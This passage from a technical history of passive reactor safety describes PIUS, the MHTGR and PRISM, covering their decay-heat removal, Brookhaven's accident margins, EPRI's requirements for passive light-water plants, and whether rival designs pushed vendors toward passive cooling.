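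The later pool also had coolers that worked without electricity. Water circulated naturally between heat exchangers in the pool and cooling towers on the roof, where air removed the heat. ABB divided the coolers into four groups and calculated that any three could keep the pool from boiling. With them working, the week-long limit no longer applied.

### Insulation, the vessel and the missing control rods

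Heat that leaked from the primary circuit into the pool could not drive the turbine, and the pool's coolers had to remove it. Ordinary insulation would have been difficult to use under water, so ABB used layers of thin stainless steel with still water trapped between them. Water conducts heat fairly poorly if it cannot circulate. According to ABB's account in the IAEA survey, this insulation and the other unfamiliar features either had passed tests or had a sound basis in other industries. The one exception it named was operation without control rods.

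ABB regarded the lack of rods as an advantage, because a rod that moves out of the core by mistake can cause a sudden rise in power. But rods also help even out the power across a large core. Forsberg noted that some designs in this class could not exceed about 700 MW (electrical), because power in a larger core could become unstable. His programme at Oak Ridge had filed five notices of invention for passive devices to control the instability.

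The concrete vessel was the largest new expense. In the later version it weighed about 63,500 tonnes and had walls 7 to 10 m thick. Weinberg's group expected PIUS to use about as much concrete and steel per kilowatt as some existing American plants, but they could not say what such a vessel would cost to build in the United States. The savings would come from equipment that ABB said PIUS didn't need, including control rods, emergency boron injection, auxiliary feedwater and containment sprays. The plant still had diesel generators to protect the owner's investment, but they did not have to meet nuclear safety standards.

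The design also reduced performance. PIUS ran at a lower pressure and temperature than an ordinary PWR, so its steam was cooler and it needed a somewhat larger turbine. Its core produced 72 kW per litre, compared with the 100 kW that Weinberg's group gave for a large PWR.

The vessel also had to keep the water in, because the core would lose its protection if the pool drained. ABB lined the cavity with steel and embedded a second steel barrier about 1 m into the concrete. No pipe could pass through the vessel below the upper density lock. The many steel tendons shared the load, so the failure of a few would not break the vessel open.

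In a preliminary risk assessment of PIUS, ABB, the Italian nuclear regulator and Italy's former state utility estimated the core damage frequency at below one in 10 million per reactor-year. They assumed that the concrete vessel was somewhat more likely to fail than a steel one, and they counted some events as core damage even though calculations showed that the core would survive. Losses of reactor water accounted for 60 percent of the total. The estimate was for a plant that nobody had built or operated. Hannerz, Nilsson and colleagues (1990) described PIUS as designed to eliminate "any possibility" of an accident that damages the core. In the IAEA survey, ABB claimed only that its analyses had found no such accident.

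### Sabotage and Forsberg's PRIME criteria

ASEA-ATOM wanted PIUS to withstand deliberate damage as well as accidents. In the first design, a huge plug covered the reactor, and only special equipment could move it. The owner would take this equipment apart and store it elsewhere. Attackers would need at least two days to reassemble it, which Weinberg's group thought would give the authorities enough time to deal with them.

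Forsberg turned similar aims into a general specification for future light-water reactors, which he called PRIME, for passive, resilient, inherent, malevolence-resistant and extended safety. Safety systems could not have moving parts, not even valves. Operators should have no reason to bypass them and no switch to turn them off, a lesson he drew from Chernobyl and the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. Designers should choose materials that remove hazards where possible. The plant should survive a brief takeover by terrorists or an attack with ordinary military weapons, and then stay safe for a week. If its staff simply abandoned it, it should stay safe indefinitely.

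PIUS had two time limits because its air coolers were vulnerable to attack. The coolers could protect the core almost indefinitely and could withstand storms and earthquakes, but they needed open access to the air, so designers could not fully shield them from an attack. Without them, the plant would have to rely on its week's supply of water.

Forsberg knew of only two designs that might meet his criteria, PIUS and a boiling-water version he had invented. Density locks of the PIUS type would not work in a boiling-water reactor, so he used a fluidic valve, a device with no moving parts that holds back the borated water only while a pump supplies the valve with a steady flow. If that flow stops, borated water floods the core. The lower pressure of a boiling-water reactor would make the concrete vessel cheaper, but he considered the design much less certain than PIUS, which had already undergone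 large-scale hydraulic tests.

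## The MHTGR and PRISM, small reactors that lose heat through their walls

PIUS protects its core only as long as its pool of water lasts. Two American companies, General Atomics and General Electric (GE), wanted reactors that needed no emergency water. They made each reactor small enough for its decay heat to pass through the vessel wall into air that is always rising past it. They also chose fuels and core designs in which rising temperature weakens the chain reaction, so power would fall even if the control rods never moved.

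General Atomics' MHTGR (modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor) uses helium as its coolant and graphite as its moderator. In the version presented to the National Research Council, a plant had four modules, each producing about 134 MW of electricity. GE's PRISM uses liquid sodium as its coolant and has no moderator, because its fuel works with fast neutrons. Its modules produced 155 MW each, and a full plant had nine. PRISM originally stood for Power Reactor Inherently Safe Module, but by 1992 the Council was using "power reactor, innovative small module".

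### Why the modules are small

As a core gets larger, its heat grows faster than its surface, so several small reactors shed heat more easily than one large one. Suppose one large reactor produces as much power as four modules, with the same shape and power density as each module. It is 1.59 times (the cube root of four) as wide and as tall as a module, so it has 2.5 times the surface of one module, while the four modules together have four times that surface. Each square metre of the large reactor's surface therefore has to pass 1.59 times as much heat.

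The surface could cope with this fairly easily. A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a rise of 12 percent in absolute temperature would be enough. The centre of the core is a bigger problem. In a solid cylinder that produces heat evenly and loses it through its side, the centre is hotter than the edge by

ΔT = *q* *R*² / 4*k*

where *q* is the heat produced per unit of volume, *R* is the radius and *k* is the thermal conductivity of the material. Because the radius is squared, a core 1.59 times as wide has a temperature difference 2.5 times as large.

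A designer can reduce the difference by lowering the power density, making the core narrower or leaving fuel out of the centre. General Atomics did all three in the MHTGR. Its fuel forms a ring around a column of plain graphite. For a ring with inner radius *a* and outer radius *b* that loses heat only outwards, the difference is

ΔT = (*q* / 4*k*) [*b*² − *a*² − 2*a*² ln(*b*/*a*)]

If the inner radius is half the outer radius, the bracket equals 0.40*b*². For a solid cylinder with the same volume of fuel, the corresponding term is 0.75*b*². The ring therefore cuts the temperature difference by 46 percent without reducing the power.

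### Coated fuel, graphite and helium

The MHTGR's fuel consists of grains about 0.8 mm across, some of uranium oxycarbide and some of thorium oxide. A layer of porous graphite surrounds each grain and leaves room for the gases that fission produces. Three more layers, of dense carbon, silicon carbide and dense carbon again, hold in the fission products. Manufacturers bond the coated particles into rods and seal the rods into holes in hexagonal graphite blocks. The fueled blocks form a ring, with unfueled graphite blocks inside and outside it.

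Graphite slows the neutrons and stores heat. It stays solid far above the temperatures at which the fuel coatings fail. Helium leaves the core at 687°C and carries the heat to a steam generator in a separate vessel. It is chemically inert and cannot boil, and it affects neutrons so little that losing it does not cause the power to rise.

If the control rods fail to drop, the rising temperature reduces the power. As the fuel heats up, the uranium-238 and thorium in it capture more neutrons without fissioning, an effect engineers call Doppler feedback.

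Decay heat has to leave by another route, through the graphite to the steel vessel, which radiates it to panels on the walls of an underground silo. Air rises through the panels by natural circulation and carries the heat outside. If the panels fail, the heat passes into the silo and the surrounding earth. The NGNP Alliance, an industry group, calls this kind of heat loss "always functional" in *Assurance of Nuclear Reactor Fuel Cooling and Integrity*. In the IAEA's scheme, the air panels are grade B and the route through the earth is grade A.

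### Losing the helium, hour by hour

Designers shaped the MHTGR around an accident in which the helium escapes and every powered cooling system fails. Their limit for the hottest fuel was then about 1,600°C. Time magazine gave nearly the same maximum, 2,900°F, for an 80 MW version with fuel in graphite balls.

The decay-heat formula gives the heat that the module has to absorb or lose. At a thermal efficiency of about 38 percent, a 134 MW module produces about 350 MW of heat. After a year at full power, its decay heat would be:

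| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Total released so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.8 MW | 18 GJ |
| 10 hours | 2.1 MW | 100 GJ |
| 1 day | 1.6 MW | 190 GJ |
| 3 days | 1.2 MW | 430 GJ |
| 10 days | 0.8 MW | 990 GJ |

The core produces about 6 kW per litre at full power, and a litre of it absorbs about 2.6 kJ for each degree of warming. By a rough calculation, the ring would warm by about 115°C in the first hour if no heat left it. The water in a large PWR would warm by about 30°C a *minute*, according to Weinberg and colleagues. The operators of an MHTGR would therefore see very little happen at first.

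A ring that lost no heat would warm by almost 670°C in the first ten hours. Starting from 700°C, it would pass 1,600°C after about 15 hours. The MHTGR stays below 1,600°C because heat spreads into the unfuelled graphite on both sides of the ring. The outer blocks warm the vessel, and the hotter vessel radiates more heat to the panels. This takes time, so the ring keeps warming after the first day, but more and more slowly. The fuel reaches its peak temperature when heat leaves the ring as fast as decay produces it. In a module of this size that takes a few days, by which time decay heat has fallen to about a third of its level after the first hour. The core then cools over days and weeks without anyone having to start a machine or supply water.

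In the late 1980s, German engineers simulated a rapid loss of coolant in a test on the AVR, a 15 MW experimental gas-cooled reactor, and the reactor responded safely. The AVR was far smaller than an MHTGR module and used ball-shaped fuel, so the test is better evidence that a small reactor can lose its heat through its walls than for any particular temperature predicted for the MHTGR.

### Air, water and defective particles

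The silicon carbide and carbon coatings must stay intact to hold in the radioactivity. The National Research Council cited preliminary tests in which almost none failed below 1,800°C, which suggests a margin of about 200°C. But the testers heated the fuel by about 50°C an hour, so it spent only about four hours between 1,600°C and 1,800°C. In the accident, the hottest fuel would stay near its peak temperature for much longer, so the Council wanted more evidence on how the coatings hold up over long periods at high temperature.

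The margin also depends on manufacturing. A core contains billions of particles, and one with a cracked or missing coating can release fission products at temperatures a sound one would withstand. Factories therefore have to keep the share of defective particles very low in every batch. General Atomics proposed to build the commercial MHTGR without the containment building that serves as a further barrier in an ordinary plant.

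Another danger is that air can mix into the vessel through the break once the helium has escaped and the pressures inside and outside are equal. Hot graphite reacts with oxygen, which adds heat and eats away the material around the fuel. The damage depends largely on how much air gets in. A single small opening admits air slowly, while openings at the top and bottom could create a draught, as in a chimney. Weinberg's group worried that earthquakes and attacks could cause this kind of damage.

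The water in the MHTGR's steam generator is at about 170 atmospheres, well above the pressure of the helium, so if a tube broke, steam would flow into the helium and could reach the core. There it would react with hot graphite to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen, both of which burn. Water also slows neutrons, so it could strengthen the chain reaction. The reactor's resistance to overheating does not remove this hazard, so keeping water out depends on sound tubes and on equipment that detects and isolates a leak.

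### PRISM's pool of sodium

In PRISM, the core, four pumps and two heat exchangers sit in one pool of liquid sodium inside the reactor vessel. Sodium boils at about 880°C at atmospheric pressure, far above its working temperature, so the vessel doesn't need high pressure to keep it liquid. If the vessel cracked, sodium would leak out but would not flash into vapor. A guard vessel surrounds the reactor vessel closely enough to catch a leak and keep the core covered.

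Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, but a sodium-cooled power plant has to use it to boil water. PRISM has a second sodium circuit between the pool and the steam generator, so a leaking steam tube would not expose the radioactive sodium to water. The steam generator has leak detectors, isolation equipment and pressure relief. Its designers expected fewer than one failure in 60 years for a nine-module plant. These measures make a sodium fire less likely and less serious, but most are engineered safeguards, and some have to operate when a leak occurs.

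The fuel is an alloy of uranium, plutonium and zirconium. The alloy conducts heat much better than the ceramic fuel of a light-water reactor, so its centre is only moderately hotter than the sodium around it.

Brookhaven National Laboratory checked the design for the NRC. In *Summary of Advanced LMR Evaluations*, Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues (1989) analysed PRISM and a rival, Rockwell International's SAFR (Sodium Advanced Fast Reactor). The PRISM modules they studied were slightly smaller than the later ones, at about 138 MW of electricity and 430 MW of heat.

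### Cooling the vessel with air

Heat from PRISM's pool crosses a gas-filled gap to the guard vessel, mostly by radiation. Air enters ducts from above ground, flows to the bottom of the silo and rises past the guard vessel to a stack. The system has no valve to open or fan to start. It runs all the time and wastes a little heat during normal operation.

Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues calculated that with the vessel at accident temperatures the air would remove 2.45 MW, close to GE's 2.42 MW. About 26 kg of air would flow past each second and warm by 92°C. The result depends partly on how well the steel radiates heat, which GE had assumed was 70 percent of the theoretical maximum. At 85 percent, the system would remove 2.86 MW. Designers might not want steel that radiates this well, since the plant would also lose more heat in normal operation.

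A module's decay heat falls to 2.45 MW after about 12 hours, according to the decay-heat formula. Until then, the sodium and steel have to absorb the excess. They have to keep absorbing it for some time afterwards because a cooler vessel loses less heat. After about five and a half hours, the hot sodium expands enough to spill over an internal barrier and run down the inside of the vessel wall, which improves the cooling.

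Partial blockages in the ducts made little difference, and even a complete blockage would leave workers time to clear some of the ducts. Brookhaven's figures imply that the vessel and its contents start at an average temperature of about 380°C, and that warming them by one degree takes about 650 MJ. With no cooling at all, decay heat would warm them by about 365°C in the first day. They would reach 705°C, one of the structural limits that the Brookhaven team used, after about 20 hours.

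### Losing the pumps when the control rods do not move

All of this assumes that the chain reaction has stopped. GE also wanted PRISM to survive if the pumps failed and the control rods stayed where they were.

Reactivity describes the tendency of a reactor's power to rise or fall. If each fission leads on average to *k* more, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is zero when power is steady and positive when it is rising. Engineers measure it in dollars and cents. Some neutrons appear seconds or minutes after a fission, and one dollar is the reactivity at which the chain reaction can sustain itself without them. Below one dollar, these late neutrons slow any rise in power. Above it, power can multiply in a small fraction of a second, too fast for any control rod to stop.

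In the loss-of-flow accident, PRISM's pumps lose power and the second sodium circuit stops carrying heat away. The pumps move sodium with magnetic fields and would stop at once without current. Spinning electrical machines keep supplying current as they slow down, so the flow decreases gradually.

The sodium now spends longer in the core and gets hotter. It becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, and in a fast reactor this adds reactivity, about 20 cents on average in the first six minutes of Brookhaven's calculation. But the hot sodium also warms the metal pads that hold the fuel assemblies apart just above the core. The pads expand and push the assemblies outwards, so more neutrons escape. The fuel also grows longer, which has a similar effect. Within a few seconds, the total reactivity is negative and the power starts to fall.

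Metal fuel helps at this stage. When power drops, the fuel cools towards the temperature of the sodium, and Doppler feedback adds reactivity back. Ceramic fuel runs much hotter inside and has stronger Doppler feedback, so it would add more reactivity and keep the power higher. PRISM's metal fuel adds little, and power falls to about 10 percent after 350 seconds.

The hottest sodium reached 787°C, 190°C below its boiling point at the pressure in that part of the core. GE had calculated a margin of 217°C. The hottest fuel stayed 241°C below its melting point.

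GE and Argonne National Laboratory call this response "inherent shutdown", although the chain reaction continues at low power. Someone still has to insert the control rods eventually, but not within minutes.

The two calculations agreed better in total than in detail. The rods hang from long shafts that lengthen as they warm, pushing the rods further into the core. GE expected this to contribute about −10 cents, and Brookhaven about −1. The reactor vessel also lengthens, more slowly, and lowers the core away from the rods. The totals were similar because both teams found that the core's spreading mattered most. The calculations were not fully independent, since Brookhaven used GE's values for the feedbacks after checking that they were plausible. But Brookhaven calculated the spreading effect separately, by a simpler method, and came within about 3 percent of GE's value.

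### Brookhaven's comparison of three designs

*Examining the Inherent Safety of Prism, Safr, and the Mhtgr* (Van Tuyle, Kroeger and colleagues, 1990) compared how the three designs stopped the chain reaction and how they removed the heat afterwards. All three relied on temperature feedback if the control rods failed and on air cooling of the vessel as the last safety-grade way to remove heat. SAFR also held up some of its control rods with magnets that would lose their magnetism above a certain temperature and let the rods fall.

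The laboratory's 1989 calculations for PRISM give the margins in more detail. In every case below, the emergency shutdown fails:

| Event in PRISM | Power after 350 seconds | Smallest margin to sodium boiling |
|---|---|---|
| Heat removal stops, pumps keep running | 9% | 470°C |
| All control rods withdraw to their stops | 161% | 379°C |
| Pumps and heat removal stop | 10% | 190°C |
| Pumps and heat removal stop while the rods withdraw | 26% | 33°C |

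In the last of these, the hot fuel would also start to react with its steel cladding. Van Tuyle and colleagues estimated that operators would have about two hours to shut the reactor down before the cladding failed in the hottest places. They considered this combination extremely unlikely.

They worried more about a less exotic variant, in which one of the four pumps stopped at once and the other three slowed down normally. The margin to boiling was then nearly zero. They thought the chance of one pump failing to slow down gradually "has to be significant" and advised GE to design for it. PRISM's passive response therefore depended on rotating machines that could fail.

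SAFR had a margin of 180°C in the basic loss-of-flow case, but its designers counted on hot sodium flowing along the control-rod shafts to lengthen them quickly. The Brookhaven team had reservations about this because a stuck rod could both prevent a normal shutdown and weaken the feedback. SAFR also ran hotter than PRISM to reach an efficiency of 40 percent instead of 32, which used up some of its margin. The team expected PRISM's margins to shrink in the same way if GE raised the steam temperature.

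The MHTGR has no exact equivalent of these margins. Its coolant cannot boil, so its limits are the temperature of the coatings and the amount of air or water that enters. General Atomics' risk assessment implied that no accident sequence with a probability above one in 100 million per year would make the fuel fail. GE had not yet given a core damage frequency for PRISM. The National Research Council concluded that it could not make a meaningful numerical comparison of the advanced designs. None had a complete, peer-reviewed risk assessment, and some of the vendors' information was promotional.

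### Boiling sodium and MacPherson's doubt

MacPherson, the adviser to Weinberg's study, had doubted that fast reactors could be inherently safe, because their chain reactions might run away. Two accidents supported his view. In 1955, part of the core of EBR-I, an experimental fast reactor, melted during a test of a feedback that increased its power as the fuel rods heated up and bowed. In 1966, a blocked coolant channel caused two fuel assemblies to melt in Fermi-1, a commercial fast reactor.

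The designers could answer that they had dealt with bowing, since supports in PRISM's core were meant to make any bending reduce the power. They could also cite two 1986 tests at EBR-II in Idaho. With the reactor at full power, operators cut off the coolant flow in the first test and the heat removal in the second. They didn't use the control rods, and the reactor's power fell on its own both times.

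EBR-II was a much smaller reactor, however, and its sodium had the opposite effect on the chain reaction. Brookhaven compared how strongly each feedback changed reactivity for every degree of warming. In the same units for both reactors, the values were:

| Feedback | PRISM | EBR-II |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler | −6.1 | −0.4 |
| Less dense sodium | +6.7 | −8.7 |
| Core spreads outwards | −6.9 | −9.3 |
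| Fuel lengthens | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| Sum | −9.0 | −23.2 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the parts of a core do not all warm equally in an accident, but they indicate that EBR-II had considerably stronger protection than PRISM would have. Van Tuyle and colleagues wrote that extrapolating from EBR-II's tiny core "is not a trivial process".

The opposite signs come from two competing effects. With less sodium in the core, neutrons stay faster, which increases reactivity, but more of them escape, which reduces it. Escape matters more in a very small core than in a larger one. For PRISM, the Brookhaven team estimated that boiling could add about five dollars of reactivity within a few seconds, well beyond the point where control rods could respond. Boiling would begin at the top of an assembly and at first reduce the power, because more neutrons would escape there. It would become dangerous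 if it spread down into the core.

The calculations supported the designers' claims for most single failures, but the hazard that troubled MacPherson remained. PRISM's sodium had to be kept from boiling, and in some accidents it would come close, so by the IAEA's definition the reactor was not inherently safe against a runaway chain reaction. GE added stops to limit how far the control rods could withdraw, and revised the design in 1990. Van Tuyle and Slovik (1992) examined the changes for the NRC in *Evaluations of 1990 PRISM Design Revisions*.

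A wider, flatter core could eliminate the positive effect, because more neutrons would escape when the sodium boiled. SAFR's core was shorter and much wider than PRISM's, and its sodium feedback was slightly weaker. But the National Research Council pointed out that GE had chosen PRISM's tall, narrow core so that a factory could build the vessel and send it by rail. A vessel wide enough for the flatter core would have to be built at the site, and GE would lose much of the benefit of a small reactor.

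## How utilities and vendors specified a passive light-water reactor

While designing PRISM, GE was also designing a small boiling-water reactor that would rely on gravity for emergency cooling. It did this work for a programme that American utilities ran through EPRI, their research organisation. Westinghouse joined the same programme with a pressurized-water reactor. The utilities set out what they were willing to buy in the Utility Requirements Document. Passive cooling entered the established line of reactors largely through this programme.

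### What utility executives would accept

In 1983 and 1984 EPRI asked a broad range of utility executives what it would take for them to order reactors again. According to Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (2011), the executives considered the licensing process unworkable and saw no plan for dealing with nuclear waste. They had not given up on nuclear power, but they wanted light-water reactors that were simpler, cheaper to run and less open to operator error. They would not welcome a radical departure from proven designs, especially one that needed a full prototype first, but they would consider passive features that made the safety systems simpler.

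These conditions excluded the PIUS prototype that Weinberg's group was then preparing to recommend, however safe it was. Vine wrote his account almost 30 years later, knowing how things had turned out, but EPRI Journal's *Designing the Advanced LWR* had described the same policy in 1986. It explained that the programme avoided radical changes so that utilities could order the new plants without waiting for expensive demonstrations.

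Starting in 1983, EPRI staff worked with the NRC to identify safety questions that might delay a future licence. Vine says they cut the list from more than 700 questions to between 50 and 70. In 1985, according to the NRC, EPRI added two projects. One was a set of requirements for large "evolutionary" plants, improved versions of existing reactors that would keep active safety systems. The passive designs came out of the other, a study of small plants.

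### Why EPRI studied small plants

The industry had long assumed that larger reactors were cheaper per kilowatt, partly because a small plant had to go through the same licensing process as a large one. By 1986 some utilities doubted this. EPRI Journal cited an Edison Electric Institute study of 600 to 1,200 MW plants that started up between 1973 and 1979. In that study, cost per kilowatt generally did not depend on plant size.

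Demand had also become hard to forecast. The country would need 42,000 MW of new capacity in the 1990s if demand grew by 2 percent a year, and roughly 500,000 MW if it grew by 4 percent. A utility whose demand grew by 300 MW a year would have spare capacity for four years after opening a 1,200 MW plant, but for only two years after opening a 600 MW one. By a common rule of thumb, no single plant should provide more than 10 percent of a utility's capacity, in case it breaks down. Few American utilities were big enough to own a 1,000 MW reactor alone under this rule, but a significant number had about 6,000 MW of capacity, which made 600 MW the right size.

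EPRI hoped that small plants would also be quicker to build. The magazine claimed that cutting the schedule from 11 years to 4 could halve a plant's cost, assuming 12.5 percent interest and construction prices that rose by about 8 percent a year, 6 points of which were general inflation. The arithmetic is right. With spending spread evenly, a plant priced at $1 billion at the start would cost about $2.9 billion after 11 years and $1.5 billion after 4. But much of that difference is general inflation, which raises all other prices too. In constant dollars, the plants would cost about $1.55 billion and $1.17 billion, a real saving of about a quarter.

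A scaled-down copy of an existing reactor would still have been too expensive, so the designers looked for simplifications that only a small plant allowed. Passive cooling was one of them, and EPRI chose it partly to make small reactors economical. Tanks large enough to flood the core by gravity were practical in a small plant but would have been much more expensive and complicated in a large one.

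### Three teams and two designs

Three teams competed in the first phase. Westinghouse, with the engineering firm Burns and Roe, designed a PWR that would drain water into its core from raised tanks. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the Three Mile Island reactors, worked with United Engineers & Constructors on another PWR. Its emergency cooling system still relied on diesel-driven pumps for some of its water. GE, Bechtel and MIT designed the BWR. EPRI chose the Westinghouse and GE designs for further development, and they became the AP600 and the simplified boiling-water reactor (SBWR).

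The federal government shared the cost. For the 1986 fiscal year, Congress authorised $4.75 million on condition that industry matched it. EPRI expected about $20 million from the Department of Energy by the end of fiscal 1989, for parts such as sealed coolant pumps for the PWR and a new depressurization valve for the BWR. In 1989 the department signed contracts with Westinghouse and GE for detailed design and certification, committing $100 million to the two projects. EPRI paid a significant part of the rest. The department's share for both designs was a fifth of what Weinberg's group had wanted for one PIUS prototype, but it did not cover building a reactor.

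### What the Utility Requirements Document required

A committee of senior executives from about 20 American and foreign utilities directed the work. The first volume of the document, which EPRI published in 1990, states policy and the main requirements. Volume II covers evolutionary plants and Volume III covers passive ones. The main differences, as EPRI's *ALWR Policy and Summary of Top-Tier Requirements* (1999) gives them, are:

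| | Evolutionary plant | Passive plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference size | 1,200 to 1,300 MW | 600 MW |
| Safety systems | Improved active systems | Mainly passive, with no need for safety-grade AC power |
| Core cooling if all AC power fails | At least 8 hours | No time limit |
| Time from first concrete to operation | At most 54 months | At most 42 months |

In a passive plant, the core had to stay within regulatory limits for at least 72 hours with no operator action. This grace period applied only to the accidents that the plant's licence had to cover, including the loss of all power. ABB wanted a grace period of a week for PIUS, even after sabotage.

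The utilities required both kinds of plant to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a tenth of the NRC's proposed limit. ABB's estimate for PIUS was lower than the utilities required. Any accident that would give a person at the site boundary a dose of 25 rem or more had to be rarer than one in a million per year.

They were stricter about experience. EPRI defined proven technology as what had clearly worked in light-water reactors or in a comparable industry, such as coal-fired power or chemical processing. Any concept that required a prototype was outside the document's scope. This rule would have excluded PIUS, although it too was a light-water reactor. The definition of proven technology left some room for passive cooling, because designers could test a valve or a tank separately and point to similar equipment elsewhere. It was harder to establish whether all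 the parts would work together, and Taylor, Stahlkopf and DeVine conceded in *Advanced light-water reactor development in the United States* (1989) that the passive plants needed more work before investors would find them attractive.

EPRI also asked designers of passive plants for a technical basis for simplifying emergency plans for the surrounding area. Utilities had a financial reason to want this. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost $6 billion but never sold any electricity, because the governor of New York would not approve its evacuation plan and the NRC could not give it a full-power licence without one.

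The document had no legal force. The NRC called it an agreement between vendors and utilities, and NRC approval of it would not have certified any reactor. But the Commission told its staff to use their review of the document to settle the main policy questions about passive plants, so vendors could learn what the regulator was likely to accept before they completed their designs. The staff finished reviewing the evolutionary volume in 1992 and the passive volume in 1994.

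### Fewer valves, pumps and pipes

Because it relied on gravity to move water, passive cooling promised to remove a lot of equipment. According to EPRI Journal, a 1,000 MW reactor might have as many as 40,000 valves, many of which its builders had added as regulations changed. Safety pumps needed other pumps to cool them, and owners had to test the diesel generators regularly under simulated emergency conditions.

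The National Research Council published a list of expected savings in 1992 that differs from the one Taylor and colleagues gave in 1989. Both compare a passive PWR with a conventional one of 600 MW. The Council also gave some figures for the BWR:

| Reduction in | PWR, 1989 list | PWR, 1992 list | BWR, 1992 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | 60% | 60% | 16% |
| Large pumps | 50% | 35% | 73% |
| Pipe | 60% | 75% (nuclear part of the plant) | not given |
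| Heat exchangers | 50% | not given | not given |
| Ventilation ducts | 35% | 80% | not given |
| Control cable | 80% | 80% (nuclear part of the plant) | not given |
| Earthquake-resistant building volume | 60% | 50% | not given |

The lists differ partly because the 1992 figures for pipe and cable leave out the turbine side. The 35 percent figure is for ducts in one list and pumps in the other, which may be a copying error. The lists are not independent, because the Council took its PWR figures from Westinghouse and from an earlier paper by Taylor and Stahlkopf. In 1986 EPRI Journal had claimed larger cuts, of over 60 percent in pumps and 80 percent in valves. All of these figures are estimates by a vendor or a sponsor for plants that had not yet been built. Using 60 percent fewer valves also would not cut the cost of a plant by 60 percent, because it still needs a reactor vessel, a containment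 building and a turbine.

### Why 600 megawatts

In 1989 Edwin Kintner, the chairman of the utilities' steering committee, called the choice of 600 MW "more or less arbitrary". He gave two reasons for it in a statement that the National Research Council reprinted. Before the programme began, several utilities had told EPRI that a plant of about that size would suit their systems better than one twice as large. The committee also wanted to distinguish the passive plant from the evolutionary one to "reduce the direct competition between the two".

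GE and Westinghouse were each developing a large plant with Japanese companies, and a passive plant of the same size might have made both designs look out of date before they had sold in the United States. GE's was an evolutionary design, the ABWR (advanced boiling-water reactor), and Tokyo Electric decided in 1989 to build two. Westinghouse's was a PWR.

No known physical limit required passive plants to stay at 600 MW. Kintner said that work by GE and Westinghouse indicated that plants of 900 to 1,000 MW were feasible, though nobody in the United States had done enough design or experimental work to know where the limit was. But Taylor and colleagues thought that plants much above 600 MW would probably be impractical or too expensive because of the size of the vessel and tanks. Kintner agreed that the first passive plants should be modest, and said many of his colleagues believed the industry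 had increased the size and power density of earlier reactors too quickly. Westinghouse later enlarged the AP600 into the AP1000.

### Did the rival designs push the vendors?

PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM promised emergency cooling without pumps, and within a few years the light-water vendors were promising it too. If the vendors were responding to these rivals, this was a case of the sailing ship effect, named after the belief that shipbuilders improved sailing ships faster once steamships threatened to replace them. *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines it as improvement that people intentionally seek in an old technology as a competing one emerges. Intention is hard to establish, because the old technology may be improving for other reasons at the same time.

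Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that other scholars had treated as model examples of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither. He concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it happens at all, and that people who know such histories only superficially easily misread them. Even the case of the sailing ships is disputed. *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* found statistical evidence that the performance of steam and sail was linked in the later nineteenth century, but shipping data cannot show what the shipbuilders intended. *The legend about sailing ship effects* describes carmakers that kept improving conventional engines and moved only slowly to electric ones. Because they faced both emission limits and new competitors, it is hard to say which they were responding to. Reactor vendors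 also faced several pressures at once.

The rivals came early enough to have had some influence. ASEA-ATOM began work on PIUS in 1979, Weinberg's group published its report in 1984, and EPRI started its study of small plants in 1985. Chernobyl came a year too late to have prompted the study. EPRI's staff clearly knew about the alternatives. Daniel Noble, who managed the programme, told EPRI Journal that small reactors could have passive safety systems "without the need for a radical new design", which suggests that readers had already heard of such designs. Researchers were also judging the two groups by the same standard. ORNL, the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, used the degree of passive safety as one of three criteria when it chose light-water, gas-cooled and liquid-metal reactors for a comparison.

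But the participants gave other reasons. John Taylor, the head of EPRI's nuclear division, wrote in 1986 that the aim was a simpler and more reliable plant that could compete with coal plants of 500 to 600 MW. His colleagues at the magazine named coal-fired plants and large nuclear plants as the competitors of small reactors. Three years later, Taylor and colleagues recalled that the passive plant had at first been "an intriguing but low priority part" of the programme, because it needed so much development and such a change in engineering philosophy. The industry would hardly have given the plant a low priority if it had feared losing its market to PIUS. Taylor and colleagues wrote that utilities became much more interested as the work went on, and they credited the technical results. The publicity that inherently safe reactors received after Chernobyl may also have contributed.

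The vendors also didn't need their rivals for the engineering ideas. *AP600; A simplified, passive APWR plant design*, a Westinghouse paper from 1989, traces the AP600 to an earlier concept for a 10 MW reactor to supply military bases with secure power. GE took the SBWR's isolation condenser, which removes heat by natural circulation, from its own early boiling-water reactors. These accounts are somewhat self-serving, since the vendors wanted utilities to see passive cooling as proven and had no reason to credit a Swedish competitor. Still, GE's early reactors did have such condensers.

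The vendors' other products are better evidence of why they chose passive cooling. Japanese utilities had decided to build GE's ABWR and Westinghouse's large PWR, neither of which had passive emergency core cooling in the Council's comparison. The same companies used passive cooling in designs meant mainly for American utilities, which had ordered no reactors since 1978 and complained about complexity, cost and regulation. This suggests that reluctant customers influenced the vendors more than competing reactors did, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies behind those reactors were courting the same customers. GE was one of those companies, so it stood to gain whether American utilities chose its SBWR or its PRISM.

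There is therefore little evidence that the vendors adopted passive cooling to fend off PIUS or the gas-cooled module. More plausibly, people like Weinberg and Lidsky helped prompt buyers and governments to ask about independence from pumps and operators, and the vendors met the request as cheaply as they could. That would still be absorption, in which an established technology adopts safety features associated with a rival and the rival then fails to displace it. Absorption doesn't require the established companies to have feared the rival. The best evidence of whether Westinghouse and GE did would be their internal papers from 1984 and 1985, when both were deciding what to offer EPRI.

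## Passive cooling in the AP600 and AP1000

Westinghouse designed the AP600 for the utilities' programme and then enlarged it into the AP1000, which produces 3,400 MW of heat and about 1,100 MW of electricity. Both are pressurized-water reactors with fairly ordinary cores and steam generators, but their emergency cooling is unusual. It relies on gravity, compressed gas and natural circulation to move water stored inside and on top of the containment building. The containment is a steel vessel inside a concrete shield building, with an air gap between them. Whatever happens inside the vessel, the decay heat eventually has to pass through the steel into that air.

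### When all AC power fails

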